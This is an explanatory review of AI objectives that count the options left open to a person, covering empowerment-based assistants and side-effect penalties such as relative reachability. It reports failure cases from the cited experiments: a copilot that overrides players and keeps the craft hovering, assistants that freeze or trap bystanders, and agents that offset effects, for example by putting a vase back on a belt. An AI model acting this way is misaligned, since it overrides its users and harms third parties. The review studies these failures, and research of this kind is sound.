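# Counting the Meaningfully Distinct Options an AI Leaves Open for a Human

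## What has to be decided before options can be counted

Several proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) give a machine an objective, meaning a quantity to maximise or minimise, that depends on how many options a person has. An option here is a future that the person could bring about through their actions. Some of these objectives reward an AI for widening a person's options, and others penalise it for closing them. Both kinds need a rule for whether two possible futures count as one option or two. Ecologists face a similar question when they measure species diversity, and so do economists and philosophers when they compare how much freedom of choice two people have.

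Suppose a traveller wants to get to the next town. Menu A offers eight trains that differ only in the colour of their seats. Menu B offers a train, a bus and a bicycle. Menu A has more items, 8 to 3, but menu B has more kinds of vehicle, 3 to 1. An AI told to offer the larger menu would choose A if it counted items and B if it counted kinds of vehicle.

The example has a precedent in economics. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible conditions on ranking menus by freedom of choice together allow only one rule, which is to count the items. They thought the rule naive. The philosopher van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, retells their counterexample, in which a person who can take a train or a red car seems to have more freedom of choice than a person who can take a blue car or a red car,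 although each has two items to choose from. Plain counting misses that difference, and it ranks menus A and B in the opposite order to the one most travellers would give.

### Why an AI would count options at all

One use for such a count is assistance. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal may guess B and open the wrong door. The paper's alternative is a robot that opens whichever doors add to the places the person can get to. Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so the four doors amount to two options, and the robot opens only B and C. This behaviour is based on empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into future states. *AvE* dealt with simulated robots and a video game,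 and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the same aim to language models that help people write code.

The other use is to penalize side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a machine that must cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward for crossing does not account for the vase, and a designer could never list every object the machine should leave alone. The designer can instead subtract a penalty for every future the machine puts out of reach. Breaking the vase removes all the futures that contain an intact vase. Their proposed penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss in how reachable each state is.

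Counting options appeals to designers because the AI needs to know little about the person. Guessing a goal goes wrong when the true goal is missing from the AI's list of candidates, or when people do not behave as the AI's model of them predicts. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency* that a machine which preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet specified it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Human goals change, they say, and nobody can identify them with certainty from outside, so their AI forms no beliefs about what a given person actually wants. It needs only a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, and a model of how the world responds. But Du and colleagues found that, in a small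 grid world, the person reached the goal in fewer steps when the AI guessed the goal than when it widened the person's options, provided the list of candidates was short and contained the true goal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a motive at the scale of whole societies. It argues that steady, unremarkable gains in AI capability could wear away human influence over the economy, culture and states until people can no longer regain it.

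A count of options has to specify whose options it covers. Heitzig and Potham point out that the side-effect penalties measure the options that the machine's actions remove from the machine's own standpoint, which may differ from the options they remove for a person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI that widens its user's options can narrow a bystander's. For the menus, the options counted are the traveller's.

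### States, actions and bits

A state is a complete description of the world, or of the modelled part of it, at one moment. The traveller's state might include their location, the time and how much money they have left. An action is something the traveller can do in that state, such as boarding the bus. Actions have uncertain results, so the model assigns a probability to each possible next state. For example, the bus might get through on nine days out of ten. When those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, researchers call the model a Markov decision process.

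A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "take the bus if it is at the stop, otherwise cycle". A trajectory is the sequence of states that results. One policy can produce several trajectories, since the bus is not always at the stop.

A state is reachable if some policy has a chance of leading to it. Krakovna and colleagues treat reachability as a matter of degree. In the simplest version of their definition, a state's reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving there under any policy. If the only way into town were a bus that gets there 90% of the time, and the traveller had one attempt, the town's reachability would be 0.9.

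There are usually more courses of action than outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a grid on which an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Two moves give 5 × 5 = 25 possible sequences. On open floor these end on only 13 different squares, because some sequences, such as north-then-east and east-then-north, lead to the same square. In a corner, where the agent stays put if it steps into a wall, they end on only 6.

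Two ideas from information theory turn such counts into something that can cope with chance. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely seat colours have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. Three equally likely vehicles have an entropy of about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). A bus that runs nine days out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because the outcome is rarely a surprise.

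Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. For an action A and the state S that results from it,

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once one knows the action. Let the traveller on menu A pick one of the eight colours at random. If the railway honours the pick, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 0, and the mutual information is 3 bits. If a guard ignores the pick and seats everybody at random, the uncertainty stays at 3 bits and the mutual information is 0: the traveller has eight buttons and none of them does anything. Suppose instead that the pick settles only whether the seat is a warm colour or a cool one, and the guard chooses among the four colours in that group. Then 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for a free choice between two things.

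These figures all assume that the state includes seat colour. If it includes only the vehicle and the town, all eight picks lead to the same state, and the mutual information is 0 whatever the guard does.

### The four decisions

The most basic decision is what unit to count. If the unit is the final state, and the state records only which town the traveller is in, menus A and B both score 1, since everything on either menu leads to the same town. If the unit is the whole trajectory, a morning on a bicycle and a morning on a bus count as different options. The AI proposals use different units. In their grid world, Du and colleagues count the distinct final positions of the person and of the blocks in the person's way. Turner and colleagues use reward functions, which are rules that score what an agent does and where it ends up. Heitzig and Potham use goals, each of which is a set of states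 that would satisfy the person. Where quantities vary smoothly, as arrival times do, there may be no natural unit, because two arrivals a tenth of a second apart are strictly different states. Du and colleagues call counting meaningless in that setting and instead measure how widely the final states spread.

The count also depends on how much weight each unit gets. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, notes that there are eight species of great ape, but that 99.99% of great apes are human. The count is eight if what matters is which species are present, but effectively one if what matters is the make-up of the population. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues concede that people often care far more about reaching some states than others, and suggest that an AI could learn suitable weights from human feedback. The count would then require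 some of the knowledge of human wishes that it was supposed to do without.

How similar two units are has to be decided separately from how much each one weighs, and leaving similarity out of the count does not avoid the decision. van Hees sets out several conditions that would make a ranking of menus respond to the distances between options, and shows that plain counting can satisfy any of them only if every pair of options is equally far apart. An index built on entropy alone makes the same assumption. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, observe that such an index gives the same score to a world split evenly between two species of fly and one split evenly between chimpanzees and seahorses. Grading the similarity of each pair would fix this, but the grades are hard to establish. Many biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee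 differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but Bervoets and Gravel doubt that they would agree on "exactly twice" as much.

The last decision is who chooses the description of the options on which the count depends. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, finds the same three questions in every field that measures diversity: how many types there are, how much there is of each, and how different the types are from one another. He argues that nobody can answer the first two without answering the third, because dividing things into types requires judging how they differ. For example, an electricity system that runs on equal parts of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas has four sources, but it is less diverse than one that runs on coal, nuclear power and renewables, which has three. "Renewables" could also be divided into wind, solar,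 hydro, tidal and more, which would raise the count without changing the system.

For an AI, the description might come from the designer who chooses the variables, from a training process that produces its own internal categories, or from the person whose options they are. This choice can change the count. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer happens to encode the actions. A designer's encoding can also merge options that differ in ways the person cares about. If blue seats mark the quiet carriage, a traveller who hopes to sleep has good reason to treat the eight trains as at least two options, and a designer who merged them all under "train" has lost that distinction.

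### Species and options

These decisions closely match the ones ecologists face. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, equates the answers to Stirling's three questions with what ecologists call richness, evenness and similarity. An option corresponds to a species, and a menu to an ecological community. Ecologists also have well-studied formulas that combine richness with evenness, above all the Hill numbers, which express diversity as a number of equally common types.

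Futures, like microbes, do not come already sorted into kinds. Biologists have classified only a fraction of the species that live in the human gut, so researchers run clustering algorithms on DNA sequences and use the resulting groups in place of species. Leinster calls these algorithms "sophisticated but somewhat arbitrary", a description that would also fit most ways of sorting the futures open to a person.

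The analogy fails for abundance. If 60 of the 100 birds in a wood belong to one species, that species has a weight of 0.6, which anyone can check by counting. The traveller takes only one vehicle this morning. The other vehicles were not taken, so they have no abundance, and their weights have to come from something other than a count.

Weighting each vehicle by the probability that the traveller would choose it can make the measure fall when an option improves. Suppose a traveller on menu B uses the train, the bus and the bicycle equally often. The entropy is 1.58 bits, which corresponds to three equally weighted options. If the railway then halves its fares, and the traveller takes the train nine times in ten and each of the others one time in twenty, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits, or about one and a half options. Yet the traveller has lost no options, and one has improved. Bervoets and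 Gravel describe the same effect among species, where adding many individuals of one species to an evenly split population lowers an entropy index. That result can be right for an ecologist who cares about balance, but it is hard to defend in a measure of freedom of choice.

An option can matter to a person who never takes it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it chooses to stay in its room. Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what an agent could do, so they calculate it with the probabilities that maximize the mutual information rather than those that describe the agent's habits. In a world without chance, this gives equal weight to every reachable state. The missing abundances are then no longer a problem, but the weights come from the mathematics and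 don't reflect what the traveller cares about.

Palaeontologists are in a partly similar position. As Stirling notes, they have little evidence of how common extinct species were, so they have to measure difference without abundance. He adds that, for living species, a measure of difference alone cannot distinguish a viable population from one that is about to die out. In the same way, it cannot distinguish a bus that runs reliably from one that is on the timetable but almost never runs. A model of the world can help by estimating how likely a traveller's attempt to take the bus would be to succeed, even if the traveller never makes one. That estimate gives a defensible weight for how available an option is, but not for how much having it would matter to the traveller.

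## Assistance that raises the number of states a person can reach

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment as a general-purpose drive that an animal or robot with no particular task would pursue for itself. Its rule of thumb was to keep one's options open. For example, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things, whatever they turn out to want. In later work, an assistant chooses its actions to raise another agent's empowerment. How well this works depends partly on what counts as a separate option when measuring empowerment, and methods differ on that.

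### From channel capacity to a count

Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as a way of sending a message. The agent picks a sequence of actions, the world responds, and the agent reads its sensors some steps later. If that reading reveals a lot about which sequence the agent picked, the agent has a lot of control. Engineers call the largest amount of information that a channel can carry its capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to later states:

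E = max I(A;S)

The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences.

In a world without chance the formula shrinks to a count, as Salge and colleagues show. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one state, so in the formula for mutual information, H(S) − H(S|A), the second term is 0. That leaves H(S), which is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely. Each then has probability 1/N, and

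E = −N × (1/N) × log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

The agent can always make the reachable states equally likely by dividing the probability evenly among states instead of among action sequences. Ten routes to the same state therefore count once, and each extra bit means twice as many reachable states.

The number of options falls when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a traveller can ask a taxi driver for either of two towns, and the driver mishears one time in ten and goes to the other. A driver who never misheard would give the traveller 1 bit, or two options. Subtracting the 0.47 bits lost to mishearing leaves 0.53 bits, or about 1.4 options. For larger problems, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average.

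A representation is the set of variables, categories and distances that someone chooses to describe and compare futures. N is the number of states that the representation distinguishes, so leaving out a variable can lower the score, as leaving out seat colour did for menu A.

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a box on an endless grid. At each of five steps, their agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. On open floor it could reach 61 squares, for a score of 5.93 bits. When the agent could push a box and a sensor recorded the box's position, the score rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or roughly 220 combinations of agent and box positions. When they dropped the box's position from the sensor reading, the score returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

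The calculation does not depend on what the box is for. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, gives the example of turning a page in a book. Using the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feel of the moving hand also counts. The paper treats two results as different if the agent can sense the difference. It accepts that an animal able to produce a flash in the dark, and to see it, gains empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

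This answer helps less when one agent assists another. The assistant does not have the person's senses, so its designer has to decide which variables make up the person's state. Even if the assistant had those senses, they would be a poor guide to what matters, because the traveller also sees irrelevant details such as seat colours.

The number of steps also affects the score. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can get from any square to any other, so every position scores the same 6.64 bits (log₂ 100). The score is also the same everywhere if the state records every past action, because then no two sequences of actions end in the same state. An assistant that maximized either score would have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

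### The spread of final positions

Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to the rest of the robot's reward, such as a penalty for collisions. In their grid world, they measured empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks in which 1,000 sampled trajectories ended. For continuous movement, they used the variance of the end states of a handful of trajectories.

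Variance measures how spread out the end points are, not how many separate options there are. Suppose one road leads to two towns 10 km apart, and another leads to ten villages in a line, each 1 km from the next. If a traveller is equally likely to end up at any place on a given road, the variance is 25 km² for the towns and 8.25 km² for the villages. The road to the towns therefore scores higher on variance but lower on a plain count of destinations. Variance also rises if something other than the traveller scatters the end points, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

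In the grid experiment, blocks that only the robot could move hemmed in a simulated person, whose goal was at a random location. Du and colleagues compared their empowerment robot with one that tried to infer the goal. With the person trapped in the centre, the inferring robot always succeeded if one of its two candidate goals was right, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the robot had moved a block onto the goal, and the person stood next to the block until time ran out. The empowerment robot succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, or 6.7 with the variance version.

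Du and colleagues then tried the variance version with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not observe the landing site's location. Twenty participants played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with a copilot whose reward included the variance of the craft's final positions, and in 17% with a copilot that lacked this bonus. They also rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

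When the bonus's coefficient was too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. A hovering craft can go in more directions than a landed one, so rewarding open options gives the copilot a reason not to land. Salge and colleagues had warned more generally that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

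### What the other agent is likely to do

Calculating empowerment means working out the results of actions the other agent may never take, which usually requires a simulator. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone. They proposed three measures based on how the other agent, which they call the leader, tends to behave.

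- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader has some chance of being, a given number of steps from now.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state at that time, so unlikely states add little.
- Immediate choice covers a single step and assumes that every action leads to a different state, which makes it the entropy of the leader's next action.

An option is therefore a state under the first two measures and, in effect, an action under the third. All three depend on what the leader tends to do as well as what it can do. A leader that has already settled on an action has an immediate choice close to 0, however many actions are available, for the same reason that cheaper train fares lowered the traveller's entropy score.

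Entropic choice can also count noise as choice because, unlike empowerment, it does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) rewarded a simulated agent partly for the unpredictability of its next state and placed it in a world of four rooms. In one room, every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. The more weight they gave to unpredictability, the more this room attracted the agent. An assistant that maximized a person's entropic choice could have a similar reason to steer the person into such a room.

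Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their measures in two small grid worlds. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor, so the assistant only had to stay out of the way. With a long look-ahead and enough weight on the future, the assistant behaved well in both. With a short look-ahead, it could leave the door shut or block the entrance to the corridor. As with the hovering craft, the leader wanted to reach a place with few onward options.

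Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method in the same two worlds, with look-aheads of 1 to 12 steps. That assistant opened the door at look-aheads of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear at 1 and 2 steps, so only a two-step look-ahead worked in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method partly measures the assistant's own freedom of movement. They try to exclude this from their measures by calculating the leader's choice with the assistant's actions held fixed.

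For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand at the same apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader collected plenty of apples, and its immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum. The average fell to 19% with a partner that moved at random, and the leader collected very few apples. An assistant rewarded only for raising the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for apples. In a game of tag, three assistants trained this way protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent feedback, because the leader's immediate choice changes from step to step, whereas the large penalty comes only when a pursuer catches the leader.

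### Futures that a network can tell apart

Counting states and sampling trajectories become impractical when there are too many possible futures. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead train a neural network to estimate what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. Unlike standard empowerment, it does not take the maximum over all possible ways of acting.

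The network converts each situation, together with the actions that the person and the assistant take in it, into a list of numbers, and does the same for each later state. Training raises the match between a situation and a state that really followed it, and lowers the match with states that followed other situations. The network also learns a version that leaves out the person's action. The difference between the two matches estimates

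log [ P(future | situation, person's action) / P(future | situation) ]

up to a constant, and serves as the assistant's reward. The assistant earns more when the person's action makes a large difference to what happens next. One option is then a future that the network has learned to distinguish from others, so the judgment of what counts as different comes from training rather than from a designer's list. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* carries the aim over to text, where the assistant writes the predictable passages and leaves the rest to the person.

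Myers and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' grid experiment with more blocks. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the old one but eventually matched it. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, and the old method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then moved to Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a simulated cook trained by imitation. The cook's average reward in three kitchens was as follows.

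| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant roughly matched or outperformed the two older methods, so it is the stronger baseline. Effective empowerment outperformed it by 21% to 40%.

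Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward that the person obtains, J. Over a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where β describes how reliably the person picks the better action and e is about 2.718. A high E therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over states, so that no state is more likely than any other to matter. If the state includes seat colour, a change of seat is then as likely to matter to the traveller as a change of destination. For rewards in general, Myers and colleagues say, the argument would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. The theorem thus supports counting every state alike only where every state is equally likely to matter.

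They also describe a case where their objective would go wrong. Having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders couples from having children.

### Whether the tests contained anything useless

Assistants that raised the number of states a person could reach usually helped, but this supports a plain count of states only if the test worlds contained things the person could control but had no use for. Without such things, being able to reach more states nearly always improves the person's chance of reaching the goal, so the tests would rarely reveal flaws in the count.

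Most of the worlds contained nothing that added reachable states without being useful to the person. In Du and colleagues' grid, the goal moved from trial to trial, so access to more squares was useful, and the person could not move the blocks. In Lunar Lander, the landing site was random, so being able to steer to many positions was useful. The two useless doors in their four-door example add no states. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, the state consisted of the two agents' positions, the door and the apple. The Overcooked kitchens contain more things that can change, but Myers and colleagues did not vary how many of them were useful to the cook.

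The closest thing to a test is a small experiment in Franzmeyer and colleagues' appendix. An assistant received one unit of each of three resources at every step and shared them between two consumers, each of whom disliked one of the three and never used it. When the assistant handed them out at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed because they did not have it. With assistants that maximized the consumers' choice, 7% to 8% failed, about the same as with an assistant trained on the consumers' preferences. But the choice measures were based on the consumers' behaviour, which never included using the disliked resource. The assistants therefore had indirect information about what the consumers wanted, which a plain count of reachable states would not have provided.

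Klyubin and colleagues' result with a pushable box suggests that a plain count of reachable states would have included useless ones. Their agent had no task, so the box was of no use to it, yet its score was highest near the box. One could test this directly by giving the person something similar, such as a board of switches that affect nothing else, and checking whether the assistant steers the person towards it.

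All of these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and only the Lunar Lander study involved real people. They are still useful evidence of what each measure rewards, which does not depend on the assistant's ability, but they do not show how capable assistants are now.

### Bystanders

Heitzig and Potham object that the channel-capacity approach does not account for whether people attain their goals, how limited their rationality is, or how to combine the power of several people. The last omission matters whenever an assistant works for one person in a shared space. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang and colleagues, measures how often such an assistant reduces a bystander's control.

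Yang and colleagues generated 400 random grids of 5 × 5 squares, each with a user, a bystander, and an assistant that worked only for the user. Walls and boxes obstructed the two simulated people, who planned routes to their own goals. Whenever one of them reached a goal, a new goal appeared on another open square. The researchers tested four kinds of assistant, each on 100 of the grids. The most limited could only push boxes next to it, and the most capable could move any box from anywhere and freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

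The measure is effective empowerment over three steps. For each first move the bystander could make, a program simulates many continuations in which everyone moves at random, and records the bystander's final square. The score is high if that square depends strongly on the first move. The score does not count box positions, so each option is one square. Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's scores over an episode, and say that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander if the total is lower than it is with an assistant that acts at random.

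Some assistants were trained to maximize the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander was worse off by this measure.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
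| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant was limited to adjacent boxes, and very different ones when it was more capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal, and used freezing to remove it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less to gain from freezing. If they are right, the 27% results more from a simplification in the calculation than from any protection for the bystander.

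The bystander lost control in several ways. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal square. Others rearranged boxes into a bottleneck and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner.

The percentages describe these grids, where the user always started in a spot where boxes could trap them, which gave the assistant plenty of reason to intervene. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, and in the last condition sometimes freezes people at random, rather than no assistant. Because any shortfall counts, the figures measure how often bystanders lost empowerment but not how much.

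Yang and colleagues argue that their measure can detect losses that a list of reachable states would miss. For example, a bystander might still end up on any square of the grid, but because of what others do rather than their own moves. The list would stay the same, but the mutual information between the bystander's actions and final position would fall.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on a further 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user obtained significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to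 put first. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them can take, which the researchers consider potentially unrealistic.

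## Side-effect penalties for options that are lost

An AI with a side-effect penalty has a task of its own and loses reward for the options it removes along the way. Krakovna and colleagues write its total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the present state, and s′ is the baseline state with which the penalty compares s. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and β sets how heavily it weighs against the task reward. Breaking eggs and breaking a vase are both irreversible, but an AI has to break eggs to make an omelette, while it can cross a room without breaking a vase. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the gain from saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

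The baseline determines which losses count against the AI, since some options disappear whatever it does. Trains leave, and people eat food. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the AI began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action.

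### Three measures of deviation

The first two measures use reachability, which in its full form takes account of time:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps from state x to state y, E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is over the AI's policies. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If the AI is certain to get from x to y in ten steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability R is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y, however many steps it takes.

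Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty in effect counts a single option. Once that option is lost, the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Relative reachability covers every state x in the set of states S:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Each term measures how much harder x is to reach than it would be from the baseline. States that are easier to reach contribute 0.

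Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a list of auxiliary reward functions. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the AI could still obtain under the i-th reward function after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The coefficient λ has the same role as β, and the division keeps the scale of the rewards from affecting the result. Because the formula takes absolute values, it counts gains as well as losses.

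All three measures, as published, concern what the AI can reach or obtain, not what a human can. This difference is not visible in many examples because the loss affects everyone, as when a vase is broken.

### Two vases

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, where the AI can break either vase or do nothing. The table shows which of the four states the AI can still reach after breaking the first vase, and which it could reach from two possible baselines, ignoring time.

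| State | From the present state | From "both intact" | From "only second broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | No | Yes | No |
| Only first broken | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only second broken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both broken | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If both vases are intact in the baseline, the AI has lost two of the four states, so the deviation is 1/2. If only the second vase is broken in the baseline, the AI has lost one state, so the deviation is 1/4. The present state can't be reached from this second baseline, but gaining it does not offset the loss. With discounting, the 1/2 becomes (1 + γ)/4, which is slightly less, because one of the two lost states was one step away from the baseline. Unreachability is 1 in both comparisons.

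If the AI breaks both vases, the relative reachability penalty rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so it does increase with the damage, but each further vase adds less. A room with a hundred vases has 2¹⁰⁰ states, one for each combination of broken and intact. Breaking any one vase puts half of these states out of reach, and each further break removes half of those that remain. The first vase therefore adds slightly more to the penalty than the other ninety-nine together, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. This gives an AI whose task requires it to break one vase little reason to be careful with the rest.

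### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and measures in small grid worlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent can get to its goal just as fast without touching the dish. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent's task is to take the vase off the belt. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays for good. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside.

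They ran each combination with 20 random seeds. The table gives the results for the versions that discount time, and the attainable utility version shown counts gains as well as losses.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Failed Box | Failed Box and Vase | Failed Box |
| Relative reachability | Failed Sushi | Failed Vase | Passed all three |
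| Attainable utility | Failed Sushi | Failed Vase | Passed all three |

The failures in Sushi came from using the starting state as the baseline. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi, so it reduced its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Unreachability passed this test only because the agent could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty stayed at 1 and did not affect the agent's behavior.

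The failures in Vase came from the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Relative reachability without discounting avoided offsetting because it did not penalize taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible.

In Box, the unreachability measure caused the failure. Even the careful push is irreversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. Unreachability was therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one, which pushes the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty was higher for that route because it rules out every state with the box anywhere else.

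An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, but 0 in Box. Sushi and Vase therefore test whether a penalty causes bad behaviour, and only Box tests whether it prevents any. The researchers also chose β separately for each penalty and world, searching for the value that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. Their results show what each penalty can achieve when someone who already knows the right behaviour sets its strength.

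The stepwise baseline also has failures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. After that, the vase would break by default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, but the same incentive made the agent in Vase put the vase back. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was part of the task, and the 2020 paper relies on the task's reward to specify that.

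"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline for a side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, who would crash by doing nothing. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

### How many options remain, and which ones

A penalty could instead penalize the AI for any fall in its empowerment, but this would miss changes in which states the AI can reach if their number stays the same. In the example with two vases, the AI can reach two states whether only the first vase is broken or only the second. Its empowerment is 1 bit either way, so the penalty for being in one situation rather than the other would be 0. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because the two sets of reachable states are not the same.

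Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with the conveyor belt. If the agent replaces the sushi with a vase and can do as many things with the vase as it could with the sushi, its empowerment is unchanged, even though the option of eating sushi is gone. Relative reachability counts the loss of each state that contained the sushi. Because it counts only decreases, the new states with a vase do not offset that loss.

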